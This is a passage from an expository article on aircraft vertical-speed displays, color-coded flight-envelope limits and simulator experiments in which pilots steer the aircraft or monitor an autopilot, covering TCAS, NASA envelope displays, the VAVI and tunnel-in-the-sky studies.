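For example, a drone is flying level at 8,000 feet, and another aircraft flying level at 9,000 feet will pass directly overhead in one minute. The required vertical separation is 500 feet. If the drone climbed at 400 feet per minute, it would be 600 feet below the other aircraft as it passed, which is acceptable. At 1,000 feet per minute, the two would meet. At 2,000 feet per minute, the drone would be 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. The display would therefore mark climb rates between 500 and 1,500 feet per minute and leave the rest of the scale clear.

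The upper clear region is correct, but it depends on the drone being able to sustain its climb. A drone that climbs at 2,000 feet per minute for half a minute and then loses power could end up where the pilot didn't want it. A descent avoids that risk, but the vertical-speed band doesn't show that it is the better choice. The software can also recommend a direction, which NASA calls directive guidance; it calls the bands suggestive guidance. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, compare bands with a display that proposes a route.

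Color can also show how urgent a conflict is. The software has three alert levels, which NASA calls preventive, corrective and warning. On some displays, green marks altitudes and headings that keep the aircraft well clear of others, yellow marks those that would trigger a corrective alert, and red marks those that would trigger a warning. If the aircraft are already too close, or soon will be whatever the pilot does, every option would be marked as bad, so the software calculates recovery bands, which mark the maneuvers that would restore separation in time.

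### Amber and red for what the aircraft can sustain

The third calculation estimates the aircraft's own safe flight envelope and involves no other aircraft. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, by Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues, describes a NASA display that makes this estimate during flight and marks the envelope's edges on the airspeed, vertical-speed and bank scales. Conventional displays already mark airspeed limits from stored tables, but the vertical-speed limits were new.

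Amber marks vertical speeds at which the aircraft can't reach trim, a steady flight condition in which the forces and moments balance. The reason is a shortage or surplus of energy. When an aircraft climbs or descends in a straight line, its airspeed changes at the rate

(T − D)/m − g sin γ

where T is thrust, D is drag and m is mass. In steady flight this is zero, so sin γ equals (T − D)/W, where W is the aircraft's weight. Multiplying by the airspeed gives the vertical speed that the aircraft can sustain:

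steady vertical speed = V(T − D)/W

Amber begins beyond the fastest steady climb and descent rates. The simulated airliner had a mass of 90,719 kilograms and weighed about 889 kilonewtons. This example assumes a true airspeed of 250 knots (129 meters per second), with invented values of 60 kilonewtons for drag and 140 kilonewtons for maximum thrust. The excess thrust is then 80 kilonewtons, and the fastest steady climb is 129 × 80/889, or 11.6 meters per second (about 2,280 feet per minute). If the engines still give 5 kilonewtons at idle, the fastest steady descent is about 1,570 feet per minute.

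An aircraft can fly in the amber region for a while. At full thrust and 3,000 feet per minute, this one would exchange speed for the extra climb, losing about half a knot every second. In a descent beyond the lower limit, it would gain speed even with the engines at idle. The same exchange between speed and height flattened the slowed descent into New York.

The software finds these limits with an estimated model of the aircraft, which it builds by fitting lift and drag coefficients to sensor readings. It then tests a grid of airspeeds and flight path angles. For each point, it calculates the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) that would produce enough lift, and then the thrust that would balance the forces. If both are within the aircraft's limits, the point belongs to the trim envelope. The display takes the steepest climb and descent at the current airspeed and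 converts them to vertical speeds. Lombaerts and colleagues left a margin of two degrees below the angle of attack at which the wing stalls, so the aircraft reaches the displayed limits before the actual ones.

Red depends on time as well. It marks vertical speeds from which the aircraft can't return to a trimmable state within five seconds. To find them, the software calculates two sets of flight conditions:

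- The forward reachable set holds every condition that the aircraft can get to from somewhere in the trim envelope.
- The backward reachable set holds every condition from which it can get back to the trim envelope.

The safe maneuvering envelope is the overlap, and red begins at its edge. The program uses optimal control to calculate what the best possible inputs could achieve, because simulating every possible control movement would take far too long. It starts from the edge of the trim envelope and works out how far that edge moves over the time allowed. The calculation took about two seconds on a laptop, compared with 80 milliseconds for the trim envelope.

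A vertical acceleration of a quarter of g changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second, or 2,400 in five seconds. If nothing else limited the aircraft, red would start at roughly 4,700 feet per minute in the example, well above the amber threshold of 2,280. The full calculation also allows for changing airspeed and model error, so the real boundary could be elsewhere. It optimistically assumes that someone applies the right controls at once, whereas a pilot who takes three seconds to notice has already used more than half of the five seconds.

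Ice changes the limits by increasing drag and by making the wing stall at a smaller angle of attack, with less lift. If ice adds 20 kilonewtons of drag in the example, the highest steady climb falls from 2,280 to 1,710 feet per minute. But the fastest steady descent rises from 1,570 to 2,140 feet per minute, because the extra drag stops the aircraft from gaining speed. At a fixed airspeed, the added drag alone moves the whole range downward without narrowing it.

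The loss of lift narrows the envelope by removing the slow end. A 20% loss of maximum lift raises the stall speed by about 12%, which would take it from 142 to 159 knots. Below that speed the aircraft can't sustain any vertical speed, so a scale that shows only vertical speed is the wrong place to look for the danger. Lombaerts and colleagues therefore present their icing results in terms of airspeed and bank angle. When the aircraft is outside the trim envelope, it has no steady rate to show, so the software calculates the limits from the point nearest the current condition in a box inside the envelope. This keeps the scale from going blank or showing meaningless values, but the limits are for a condition that the aircraft isn't in.

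### What a color can and cannot convey

The three systems differ in what they assume as well as in what their colors mean.

| System | Red | Other colors | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Avoid these rates now | Green: fly these rates now | The other aircraft keeps its present course and the pilot responds in time |
| Detect-and-avoid, on some displays | This choice would trigger a warning | Yellow: lesser alert. Green: stays well clear | The other aircraft doesn't maneuver |
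| NASA envelope | No return to steady flight within five seconds | Amber: no steady flight at this rate | The model of the aircraft is accurate |

The same climb rate could be green for avoiding a collision and amber for sustaining flight, and both colors would be correct. At the highest altitude an aircraft can hold, it has almost no excess thrust, so amber would begin just above zero on NASA's scale. Yet EUROCONTROL tells pilots not to assume that they can't follow a climb advisory there, because they can trade airspeed for height. At a true airspeed of 450 knots with no excess thrust, an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute loses about 0.6 knots every second, or less than 20 knots in half a minute. Some TCAS installations rule out climb advisories at such altitudes, and a stall warning takes priority over any advisory. A scale that combined both sets of colors would need a similar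 order of priority.

Red can also have several causes within a single system. In one of NASA's simulated failures, the stabilizer, the part of the tail that helps balance the aircraft in pitch, was at an extreme setting, so the elevator had to counteract it and had little movement left. For a setting like this, Lombaerts and colleagues calculated that the maximum speed in level flight would fall from 180 to 100 meters per second (about 350 to 195 knots). The climb-rate limit also fell, and red then meant that the crew could lose control of the aircraft's pitch. The colored limits didn't show the cause, and one crew in the simulator thought they were a software error. A short label naming the cause would help more than another shade of red, although it would take up room on a crowded display.

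An uncolored stretch of NASA's scale shows only that the aircraft can sustain that rate, not that the pilot should fly it, since it may still lead into a hill. A TCAS scale with no colors is even weaker evidence that a rate is safe, because TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Bands can also have opposite meanings. One NASA description of DAIDALUS defines them as maneuvers that keep the aircraft well clear, and another defines them as areas to avoid. A remote pilot needs to know which meaning applies before relying on a shaded segment.

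Hard edges between colors exaggerate small differences, as the outline of a hurricane cone does. In the drone example, a climb at 490 feet per minute is marked clear and one at 510 is not, though the resulting separation differs by only 20 feet after a minute. A second color, such as amber before red, makes the change more gradual. Too many colors would make the scale slower to read, which is a problem when an advisory requires a response within five seconds.

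Roughly one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, the two colors a resolution advisory depends on. Medical standards require airline pilots to be screened for this, but people using drone or car displays may never have been tested, and glare or a fading screen can make colors hard for anyone to distinguish. Designers usually pair each color with a second cue, such as shape. On TCAS traffic displays, aircraft that pose no immediate threat are diamonds, those that have caused a traffic advisory are yellow circles, and those that have caused a resolution advisory are red squares. The FAA points out that the symbols let pilots recognize an aircraft's status at a glance, without working it out from range and altitude.

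Cues other than color are less consistent on the vertical-speed scale itself. *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*, by Evans, Young and colleagues, describes a later version of NASA's envelope display with plain amber segments and segments of alternating red and black, which pilots can tell apart by pattern even without color. TCAS relies more on voice commands to supplement its red and green arcs. A pilot who can't tell the arcs apart knows which way to go after hearing "Descend, descend", but still has to work out where the green arc begins.

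## Experiments with pilots who steer the aircraft

A pilot who steers by hand can use a projected path every second, and sees at once how it responds to each movement of the controls. This makes the effect of a display fairly easy to measure. If the display helps, the aircraft should stay closer to the planned path, hold its vertical speed more steadily or touch down more gently. Experimenters have found closer path-following and steadier vertical speed more often than gentler touchdowns. Some of them changed the display and also made the aircraft itself easier to fly, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

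### A predicted point and a predicted path

An airliner descends toward the runway at an angle of about three degrees, which is too steep for a comfortable touchdown. About 50 feet above the runway, the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a maneuver called the flare. The pilot has to judge when to start and how hard to pull, and can make up for a late start by pulling harder.

Arents, Groeneweg and colleagues (2011), in *Predictive Landing Guidance in Synthetic Vision Displays*, tested whether a prediction helps with the flare when the pilot can't see the runway. Ten airline pilots, with 7,237 flying hours on average, landed a simulated Boeing 747 at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Each run began at 1,000 feet and took about 90 seconds, and each pilot flew five runs with each of five displays:

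- a conventional flight display, with a poor but usable view out of the window
- a computer-drawn view of the ground, with a marker for the aircraft's current direction of travel
- the same view and marker, with more detailed ground textures
- the plain view, with a cross where the aircraft would be in five seconds
- the plain view, with the whole projected path for the next five seconds

Pilots had no outside view with the last four displays, which all drew the planned path as a tunnel in the sky for the pilot to fly through.

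The researchers had chosen the five-second horizon by simulating landings with a mathematical model of a pilot. A landing counted as a success if it touched down at less than 0.914 meters per second (180 feet per minute) and used less than 366 meters of runway, and five seconds gave the most successes. In theory, the pilot can also use this horizon to time the flare, which should begin when the cross reaches the runway.

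Pilots followed the vertical path about as accurately with the cross as with the conventional display and the outside view, and significantly more accurately than with the other computer-drawn displays. Showing the whole projected path did not give this benefit. Pilots also rated the workload highest with this display, mainly because it frustrated them, and said they would rather see the path only just before the flare. The reported statistics imply that the choice of display accounted for about 31% of the variation in vertical path error that remained after removing differences between pilots.

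Both predictors seem to have helped pilots time the flare. Pilots began it at 50 to 60 feet with either predictor, as they did with the outside view, but lower with neither a predictor nor ground textures. The textures corrected the timing just as well without adding a symbol. The differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured the start of the flare by the time left before contact instead of by height.

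On average, pilots touched down too hard with every display, and significantly harder with all four computer-drawn views than with the real view. The amount of runway they used hardly differed. Arents and colleagues think pilots pulled back too abruptly without the outside view, although the difference in how fast they pulled was not significant. Another possible cause is that the screen squeezed a 60-degree view into less than 20 degrees of the pilot's field of vision, which could make the runway seem to be in the wrong place.

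Starting the flare at the right height was therefore not enough. The cross cued pilots to begin the flare but gave them little help with how hard to pull, and three of them asked for direct commands during the flare instead.

### Altitude, vertical speed and limits in one figure

Vertical speed matters even more when an aircraft lands vertically. A helicopter that sinks too fast at low forward speed can descend into its own downwash and lose lift. In *An Ecological Perceptual Aid for Precision Vertical Landings*, Smith (2006) describes an MIT display for such landings, the Vertical Altitude and Velocity Indicator (VAVI). A marker with two arms slides along an altitude scale. The arms tilt up in a climb and down in a descent, and lie flat in a hover. A red zone shows which descent rates are unsafe, and a clock gives the time to touchdown. The pilot can see the height, vertical speed and safety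 margin together, without having to work out how separate numbers relate.

Smith recruited 31 people with experience of helicopters, airplanes or computer flight simulators. Nine could not reach the required skill within 50 minutes of training. The other 22 flew a simulated Harrier jump jet with either the VAVI or a conventional display. They hovered for 20 seconds at a set height, then descended. In one flight they had to descend at a constant 100 feet per minute. In the other, their rate in feet per minute had to match their height in feet, so they descended at 150 feet per minute from 150 feet and slowed as they got lower.

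| Average result | VAVI | Conventional display |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical-speed error, constant rate | 65 ft/min | 111 ft/min |
| Vertical-speed error, changing rate | 63 ft/min | 123 ft/min |
| Error in stopping at the hover height | 17 ft | 21 ft |
| Drift in height during the hover | 3.7 ft | 5.1 ft |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 10 | 5.0–5.1 | 5.7 |

Only the improvement in vertical speed was statistically significant (p = 0.026), and it was substantial, at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. However, the scoring was lenient because it ignored small errors and any time the aircraft was climbing. Smith also found a significant reduction in workload when comparing the three best performers from each group, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, chosen because they had done well.

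The conventional display did not mark unsafe descent rates, so the VAVI group had information that the other group lacked. The VAVI group's advantage could have come from combining the figures, from the red zone or from both. Participants' comments suggest that it came at least partly from the red zone. Many said that the zone caught their attention when it changed color and prompted them to add thrust. About half used only the right arm, and two never noticed the left one. One person with the conventional display did not realize that the descent was out of control until after reaching the ground.

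### Color that appears when something is wrong

A Coventry University experiment isolated the effect of color more cleanly. In *With Flying Colours*, Blundell, Scott and colleagues (2020) had nine airline pilots and 18 people who were not professional pilots fly a simulated light jet on a desktop computer. Everyone flew the same 20-minute route twice, once with all the symbols green and once with airspeed, altitude and bank indicators that turned amber and then red when the aircraft strayed too far from its assigned values.

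Color reduced the average airspeed error by about one knot, roughly a third of the three-knot gap between professional pilots and less experienced ones. Most of the improvement was among the less experienced pilots, whose error in descents fell by 1.7 knots, compared with 0.4 for the professionals. In turns, color reduced the bank-angle error by almost two degrees for both groups.

Altitude control did not improve, even though the altitude scale also changed color, turning amber at an error of 50 feet and red at 60. An aircraft drifting away at 300 feet per minute passes from one limit to the other in two seconds, so the amber stage gave hardly any warning before the red. Participants rated the colored version 0.36 points higher on a seven-point usability scale, but their workload ratings did not change.

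Blundell and colleagues think color helped by drawing attention back to values that people had stopped checking. A pilot in a turn watches the heading change and can forget about airspeed until the scale turns amber. Most participants described using the colors this way when their scan of the instruments broke down. The experiment did not test a colored vertical-speed scale, because the researchers had left vertical speed off the display to make the task harder. It does support using color sparingly, to mark a departure from the plan.

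### Predicting where the aircraft will hover

Electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, which companies are developing as air taxis, have to slow from winged flight to a hover above a small landing pad. *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas* (Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues) describes the method of a NASA simulator study of this maneuver, completed in 2024. The simulated aircraft had lifting rotors for hovering and a separate propeller for forward flight. Eleven pilots, eight from government regulators and three from manufacturers, trained for a day and then each flew 45 approaches.

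The study compared three levels of assistance:

- **Level 0:** The map showed a line for the predicted track. The pilot slowed the aircraft by hand, and a hover mode engaged below 10 knots.
- **Level 1:** The aircraft slowed automatically by 2.5 knots every second and corrected its heading for the wind. The map showed where it was expected to come to a hover, but a change in the wind could move that point.
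- **Level 2:** The pilot chose a hover point fixed to the ground, and the automation adjusted the deceleration to reach it.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters because an uncorrected change in the wind could move the stopping point well outside NASA's standard for desired performance, which was a touchdown within five feet of the target. By an approximate calculation, slowing from 70 knots to a stop at 2.5 knots per second takes 28 seconds and about 1,650 feet. If nothing corrected for it, a five-knot change in the wind could move the stopping point by up to about 240 feet.

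In *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts for a Lift Plus Cruise* (Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues, 2025), pilots generally landed closest to the target with level 2. At levels 0 and 1, some landings in a tailwind were far from the target, especially after steep approaches. Level 2 also shortened the time spent hovering, which matters because hovering drains the battery. On the final-approach runs, every level 2 landing met at least the "adequate" limit of 30 seconds, while a significant share of level 0 landings did not. All but one pilot preferred level 2. The researchers caution that 11 pilots are enough to show trends but too few for a full statistical analysis.

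Some measures did not improve. Errors in following the vertical path were similar at every level and depended more on each pilot's technique. Vertical speed at touchdown was already good in almost all conditions, so it had little room to improve. At every level, at least half the pilots braked too hard for passenger comfort on steep approaches with a tailwind and low cloud, because they had too little time to slow down.

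The display and the controls changed together, so the improvements can't be credited to the predicted hover point. Levels 1 and 2 both put a hover point on the map and slowed the aircraft automatically, but only level 2 corrected the aircraft's motion toward that point. With level 2, pilots made almost no throttle adjustments near the end, and their landings were more consistent. The added control therefore seems to have mattered more than the symbol. Testing the symbol's effect separately would require a condition that NASA did not include, in which pilots see the predicted hover point but slow the aircraft by hand.

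### Guidance for people who have never flown

*Piloted Simulation Assessment of Minimum-Energy Transition Control Strategies*, by Kang, Lu and colleagues, reports an experiment at Cranfield University that kept the controls the same and changed only the guidance. The participants were five people with no flight-simulation experience, five with simulator experience and two certified pilots. They had to accelerate a simulated electric aircraft from a hover to 105 knots and then slow it back to a hover, following an acceleration profile that used as little energy as possible. An autopilot held the height, and nobody had to steer left or right. In some trials a symbol showed the target acceleration, while in others participants had to follow the profile from a briefing.

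With the symbol, participants across the three groups met 92% of the criteria for desired performance. They also followed the energy-saving profile more accurately and rated their workload lower than they did without the symbol. This is good evidence that a display can help beginners when the controls stay the same. But the symbol showed a command to follow rather than a projected path, and without it participants had to remember a fairly complicated profile. They also had only 30 minutes of practice.

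Without guidance, some participants made mistakes when the automation changed modes near the hover. At higher speeds, pulling the stick back slowed the aircraft. Near the hover, stick position commanded speed instead of acceleration, so participants who kept pulling back to slow down commanded the aircraft to fly backward. The target symbol reduced such mistakes by showing participants what to do, but they did not necessarily understand the new mode.

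Easier controls also help beginners. A US Air Force project trained 83 people, half experienced pilots and half novices, in two simulators. Aviation Today (2022) reports that the novices improved rapidly in two hours, especially with more automation, but did not reach the pilots' level. Performance varied much more in hovering than in other tasks, and helicopter pilots had an advantage over airplane pilots when there was less automation. According to HAI, a helicopter trade association, each simulator represented a different manufacturer's aircraft, so automation was probably not the only difference between them.

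*Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (2024) examines how 11 helicopter pilots and 28 airplane pilots performed after about two hours of training. Automation improved takeoff and hovering even for the helicopter pilots, who already had those skills. Because these gains do not depend on displaying a projected path, they suggest that much of the improvement in NASA's hover study could have come from the controls alone.

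### When the path holds too much attention

Guidance that people follow closely can cause what human-factors researchers call attentional tunneling, in which a person attends to one source of information for too long and misses an event outside it. Tunnel-in-the-sky displays are an obvious concern because they show the pilot an attractive picture of the path and make following it a continuous task.

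A tunnel could in principle reduce the attention that steering requires, since its walls show how much error the pilot can safely ignore. The tunnel in the landing experiment was too narrow to help much with this. It was 50 meters wide all the way down, less than the wingspan of a real 747-400, which is about 64 meters. Pilots stayed much closer to the centerline than with the conventional display, and the choice of display accounted for about two thirds of the variation in sideways error once differences between pilots were removed. But an airliner at 1,000 feet doesn't need to be flown that precisely. Two pilots wanted a wider tunnel at greater heights so that they could stop correcting tiny errors, and two others wanted it removed or replaced with a flat indication of the path.

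In eye tracking at Cranfield, participants similarly looked at the target symbol more often and for longer than at the attitude display, the altitude or the view outside. They also blinked more with the guidance, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort, even though participants rated their workload as lower. Blinking is an indirect measure of effort. Looking at a useful symbol is a mistake only if something important happens elsewhere, and the Cranfield task gave participants nothing else to look out for.

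Pilots using head-up displays, which project symbols onto their view of the outside world, can still attend to the symbols and miss what is behind them. Blundell and colleagues cite research that links this to how much the pilot has to take in, how much they expect the event and how eye-catching the symbols are. Color helped with airspeed, but it also makes the symbols more eye-catching, so it could make a pilot slower to notice another aircraft on the runway. The Coventry team recommended testing for this but did not do so.

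NASA's hover study came closer to testing whether pilots notice unexpected aircraft. In some approaches, the pilot had to maneuver because of slow aircraft ahead, departing aircraft or aircraft taxiing to the landing pad. Lombaerts and colleagues warn that the higher levels of assistance needed more information on the displays, which increased the risk that busy pilots would lose track of nearby traffic. They don't report how often pilots missed an aircraft. Feary and colleagues also note that the pilots knew to expect traffic, so even if they had noticed every aircraft, that would not show that they would notice one they didn't expect.

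Surprise is difficult to study because a pilot who has found a vehicle on the runway will look for one on every later approach. Each participant therefore provides about one useful observation of surprise, but can provide dozens of measurements of path error. If three out of ten pilots missed the vehicle, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A small experiment can therefore show quite convincingly that a tunnel improves tracking, but it can barely measure the tunnel's main danger, which is that pilots miss unexpected events.

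The experiments offer partial remedies. Color that appears only at a limit can bring a pilot's attention back to a neglected instrument, as it did at Coventry, but it can't mark an aircraft that the system hasn't detected. The ground textures in the landing experiment corrected the timing of the flare without giving pilots another symbol to follow. Some VAVI users kept track of its arms in their peripheral vision, which may leave more time to look outside. Three pilots in the landing study suggested hiding the predictors above 200 feet, which would be easy to test. None of these experiments measured whether such changes help pilots notice something unexpected.

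### From steering to supervising

Pilots' better tracking with these displays should not carry over to supervisors. When an autopilot is flying, it determines how accurately the aircraft follows its path, and a person who only watches can't improve that by seeing a cross or a tunnel on a display. The reductions in control effort don't carry over either, since a supervisor rarely touches the controls.

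The benefit of making a limit conspicuous is more likely to carry over to supervisors. Like pilots in a turn, they can stop checking airspeed, and an amber scale should attract their attention too. The landing results are also relevant to takeovers. A projected path may show a supervisor when to act, but someone who has just taken the controls still has to judge how much to pull or how much power to add, and has had less recent practice than the pilots who landed too hard.

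Accurate steering with a short prediction is poor evidence that people will recognize when a long one is wrong. A pilot using a five-second predictor moves the controls, sees the cross shift and soon finds out whether the prediction was right, so over several landings the pilot can learn how far to rely on it. A supervisor with a five-minute projection gets much less feedback, and the projection depends on mode changes that someone else programmed.

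It is less clear whether attentional tunneling would be better or worse for a supervisor, who doesn't have to keep a symbol inside a tunnel and is freer to look away. But a smooth line that always ends in the right place gives them little reason to check anything else. NASA's level 2 is close to this, because the pilot chooses a point and then mostly watches the aircraft go there. Its accurate landings are therefore largely evidence about the automation rather than the display. To test the display, an experimenter would have to give the automation the wrong hover point, or put another aircraft on the pad, and measure how soon the pilot noticed.

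## Experiments with pilots monitoring an autopilot

A good way to test a display for supervisors is to have the automation do something unwanted and measure how soon the person watching notices. Vakil ran such a test at MIT in 1996 with eight airline pilots, who took turns in the captain's seat of a simulator as the pilot monitoring. On an airliner, the pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring checks what happens and speaks up if something is wrong. A researcher acted as the pilot flying, set the autopilot and responded to recorded air traffic control instructions.

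The pilots pressed a button and explained their concern aloud if the autopilot changed mode without a command, if the researcher made a mistake, or if anything looked unsafe. The rest of the time, they used a side stick to keep a drifting bar centered on the screen, because the workload from monitoring alone had been unrealistically low. Each pilot watched two matched sets of flights, one with a vertical situation display and the other with a blank rectangle in its place. The flights lasted about five minutes, and a third of them contained no problems.

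### Seven problems at MIT

Vakil recorded when pilots reported five of the problems. For the other two, he measured how far the aircraft had strayed from the correct altitude by the time pilots reported the problem.

| Problem | Average effect of the display | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep to sustain, airspeed falling | Reported 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent too steep, airspeed rising | Reported 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
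| Glide-slope signal lost on approach | Reported 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind pushes the aircraft off the planned path | Reported 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| Flaps lowered too early, causing a sudden climb | Reported 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
| Autopilot fails to level off | 46 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Researcher selects the wrong altitude | 117 feet more deviation | Not significant |

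The clearest results came from two scenarios in which the autopilot had an instruction that the aircraft couldn't carry out. In the descent, a controller wanted the aircraft at 17,000 feet immediately, and the researcher selected such a high vertical speed that the airspeed rose toward its limit. A protective mode would then take over and flatten the descent, so the aircraft would cross the next waypoint too high. In the climb, a controller asked for a vertical speed that the aircraft couldn't sustain up to 35,000 feet. The display showed the coming bend in the path and marked where the mode would change.

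With the display, pilots could report these problems before the protective mode engaged. Some also told the controller how far past the waypoint the aircraft would reach its altitude, not just that it would miss the restriction. An airliner covers seven or eight nautical miles in a minute at these heights, so a minute's notice gives the crew and controller time to agree on another plan.

The ordinary instruments showed most of the same information, but in separate places. The airspeed scale showed the speed approaching its limit, and an arc on the map showed where the aircraft would reach the selected altitude. Pilots without the vertical display had to combine these to work out what the autopilot would do next.

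The vertical display made no measurable difference when a single instrument showed the problem directly. When the autopilot flew through 11,000 feet instead of leveling off, pilots tended to be watching the altitude scale. When the researcher dialed in the wrong altitude, pilots watched the researcher do it, and one remarked that the vertical display was the wrong place to catch such a mistake. One pilot without the display missed this error. When the aircraft suddenly pitched up, pilots saw the nose rise on the main flight display and called for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. They looked at the vertical display afterwards to find out why the aircraft had pitched up.

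The tailwind flight fits this pattern less well. The display could show in advance that the autopilot would leave the planned path to control its speed, much as it did in the steep descent, but only one pilot seemed to use the prediction. Vakil suspects the pilots had too little experience with this part of the automation.

A confidence level of 95% means roughly that a difference this large would turn up less than one time in 20 if the display had no effect. If the display had no effect on any of the seven problems, and the tests were independent, the chance of two or more such results would be about 4%. The gains in the climb and the descent are therefore probably real, but with only eight pilots, their exact size is uncertain.

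The glide-slope result is much weaker, because one or two of seven tests should reach the 80% level by chance. The glide slope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The result would matter if it were real, because when the beam failed, the autopilot held its current vertical speed, on a path that met the ground short of the runway. At a typical approach rate, an aircraft loses about 200 feet in 17 seconds.

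After each flight, Vakil questioned the pilots and rated whether they had missed the problem, reacted by procedure or understood it. The combined ratings were better with the display, at 90% confidence. In the sudden climb, pilots with the display reacted no faster but understood more. They noticed that the autopilot was climbing toward an altitude the researcher had set in case of a go-around.

All eight pilots called the display at least "somewhat valuable". They also rated it better than existing equipment for monitoring altitude, although the measurements showed no significant benefit for that task. The pilots were volunteers, so they may have been inclined to like new equipment.

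Besides the unusually predictable autopilot, other features of the experiment favored the display. Pilots knew that most flights would contain a problem, and their briefing told them that they could press the button as often as they liked. Vakil doesn't report how often they pressed it when nothing was wrong, so they may have reported problems sooner partly because they were more willing to raise an alarm. They also had no control over the aircraft, so although they noticed some problems sooner, the results don't show that they would have dealt with them better.

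### Ice and a misplaced stabilizer

Lombaerts and colleagues had ten two-person airline crews fly difficult approaches to Memphis in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had 14,700 flying hours on average. Each flight began with the autopilot following a complete programmed route, but the pilot flying could change the settings or steer by hand. The study therefore combined monitoring and flying, as normal airline work does.

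The crews flew with conventional displays, including a vertical situation display, and also with three additions to them: a projected path reaching five minutes ahead, colored limits for airspeed, vertical speed and bank, and alerts when the projected path would cross a limit. The crews received all three additions together, and half of them flew with the additions first.

In the icing flight, a message told every crew that there was ice on the wings, but the limits on the conventional airspeed scale didn't account for the ice. The route required the aircraft to slow to 210 knots while turning and then to 170 knots, and both slowdowns brought it near a stall unless the crew extended the flaps earlier than usual. With conventional displays, six of the ten crews went below the safe limit without realizing it. They didn't necessarily stall, because the limit included a safety margin.

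With the additions, the crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and stayed further from a stall. This is some of the strongest evidence for any of these displays, because it concerns what crews did. The crews already knew about the ice but had no figure for how much speed they now needed. The difference in margins was statistically significant, though Lombaerts and colleagues caution that it comes from only ten crews.

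This is weaker evidence for vertical-speed displays, because the relevant limits were on the airspeed and bank scales. Crews changed when they extended the flaps, which suggests that they used the airspeed scale. They ranked the airspeed limits as most useful, followed by bank angle and then vertical speed. A few pilots commented that the vertical-speed markings were the smallest and newest part of the display.

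The stabilizer flight tested those markings more directly. The stabilizer was stuck and the elevators were already near their limit when a controller ordered a go-around because of traffic on the runway. Adding thrust and climbing steeply could use up the remaining elevator movement, leaving the crew unable to stop the nose from rising. The safe response was to climb more gently and keep the speed down.

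On average, crews climbed less steeply with the new displays. Six of the ten kept a larger margin of elevator movement than with conventional displays, three kept a smaller one, and one barely changed. If the displays made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about half the time, so the count of crews is almost no evidence of a benefit. Crews also kept better speed and climb margins on their second attempt, whichever displays they used first, so practice may have mattered as much as the equipment.

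The markings also did not always show when the aircraft was in danger. Lombaerts and colleagues found moments when the elevators ran out of safe movement although airspeed and vertical speed were both within their calculated limits, and other moments when the aircraft passed those limits and the elevators still had room to move. One likely reason is that the software calculates what the elevators need in steady flight, and a go-around is not steady. The researchers had deliberately not explained the failure beforehand, to see whether the display made sense without an explanation. For most crews it apparently did not, since few pilots worked out why the limits had become stricter.

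Lombaerts and colleagues warn that they tested several new technologies with too few crews to draw strong statistical conclusions about any one aspect of the experiment. In *Trajectory Prediction and Alerting for Aircraft Mode*, Shish and colleagues conclude only that the projected path and the alerts could improve pilots' awareness of what the automation is doing and will do.

### Ratings from the two pilots

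NASA's Langley Research Center tested the additions one at a time. From November 2015 to January 2016, eleven airline crews each flew about 20 short flights in a simulator modeled on the Boeing 787. In one type of flight, a faulty altimeter read eight feet below ground when the aircraft was about 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle then cut the engines to idle, as if for landing. In other flights, controllers left the crew too high and fast, or a tailwind disrupted the planned descent.

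Both pilots filled in questionnaires after each flight. Evans and colleagues compared the ratings for each display with ratings from the same type of flight with standard equipment, which already included a vertical situation display with the simple white line. They had 18 pairs for the projected path and 14 each for the colored limits and the energy alerts, which warned that the aircraft would soon have too much or too little speed or height.

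| Display | Pilot | Workload | Awareness | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected path | Flying | Modestly lower | Higher | A− |
| Projected path | Monitoring | Very slightly lower | Higher | A− |
| Colored limits | Flying | Modestly higher | Higher | A |
| Colored limits | Monitoring | Slightly lower | About the same | A |
| Energy alerts | Flying | Higher | Lower | C |
| Energy alerts | Monitoring | Lower | Higher | C |

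None of these measures differed significantly between the two roles in the statistical tests, so the observed differences could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues do offer explanations, suggesting, for example, that the colored limits mainly help the pilot flying, as their designers intended. But it would be unwise to design a separate display for each pilot based on these differences.

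"Awareness" here also means something different from noticing a problem. The pilots rated how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available, each from 0 to 100. The score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

If a pilot rates understanding at 70, demand at 60 and supply at 50, the score is 60. If demand falls to 40 and the other ratings stay the same, the score rises to 80. A display can therefore raise the score just by making a flight feel easier, even if the pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing.

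The pilots also misjudged their colleagues' workload, estimating that a new display had reduced it considerably more than the colleagues' own ratings showed. A captain who thinks a display has freed the first officer to watch for problems may expect more monitoring than the first officer can give.

The highest grade, an A+ from pilots monitoring, went to a display that showed which instruments had failed and which systems depended on them. It had no projected path or vertical-speed markings, and it came with shorter checklists. Workload also fell markedly in both roles. The shorter checklists probably explain much of this, since they removed work instead of adding something to look at.

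Pilots' comments on the projected path were mostly enthusiastic. They liked having a second place to check for mode changes. Some warned of clutter, and some wanted a clearer difference between the green and white lines and training in what each meant. One pilot thought the path might be more useful to less experienced colleagues who hadn't yet seen all the possible mode changes. The experiment couldn't test this, because even its least experienced pilot had 5,000 hours.

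### Fuel, speed brakes and forgetting

Langley later tested the projected path with ten more crews on flights from Washington to New York's Kennedy airport. The flights included the early slowdown before CAMRN, so Etherington and colleagues could see whether the green line changed what crews did there.

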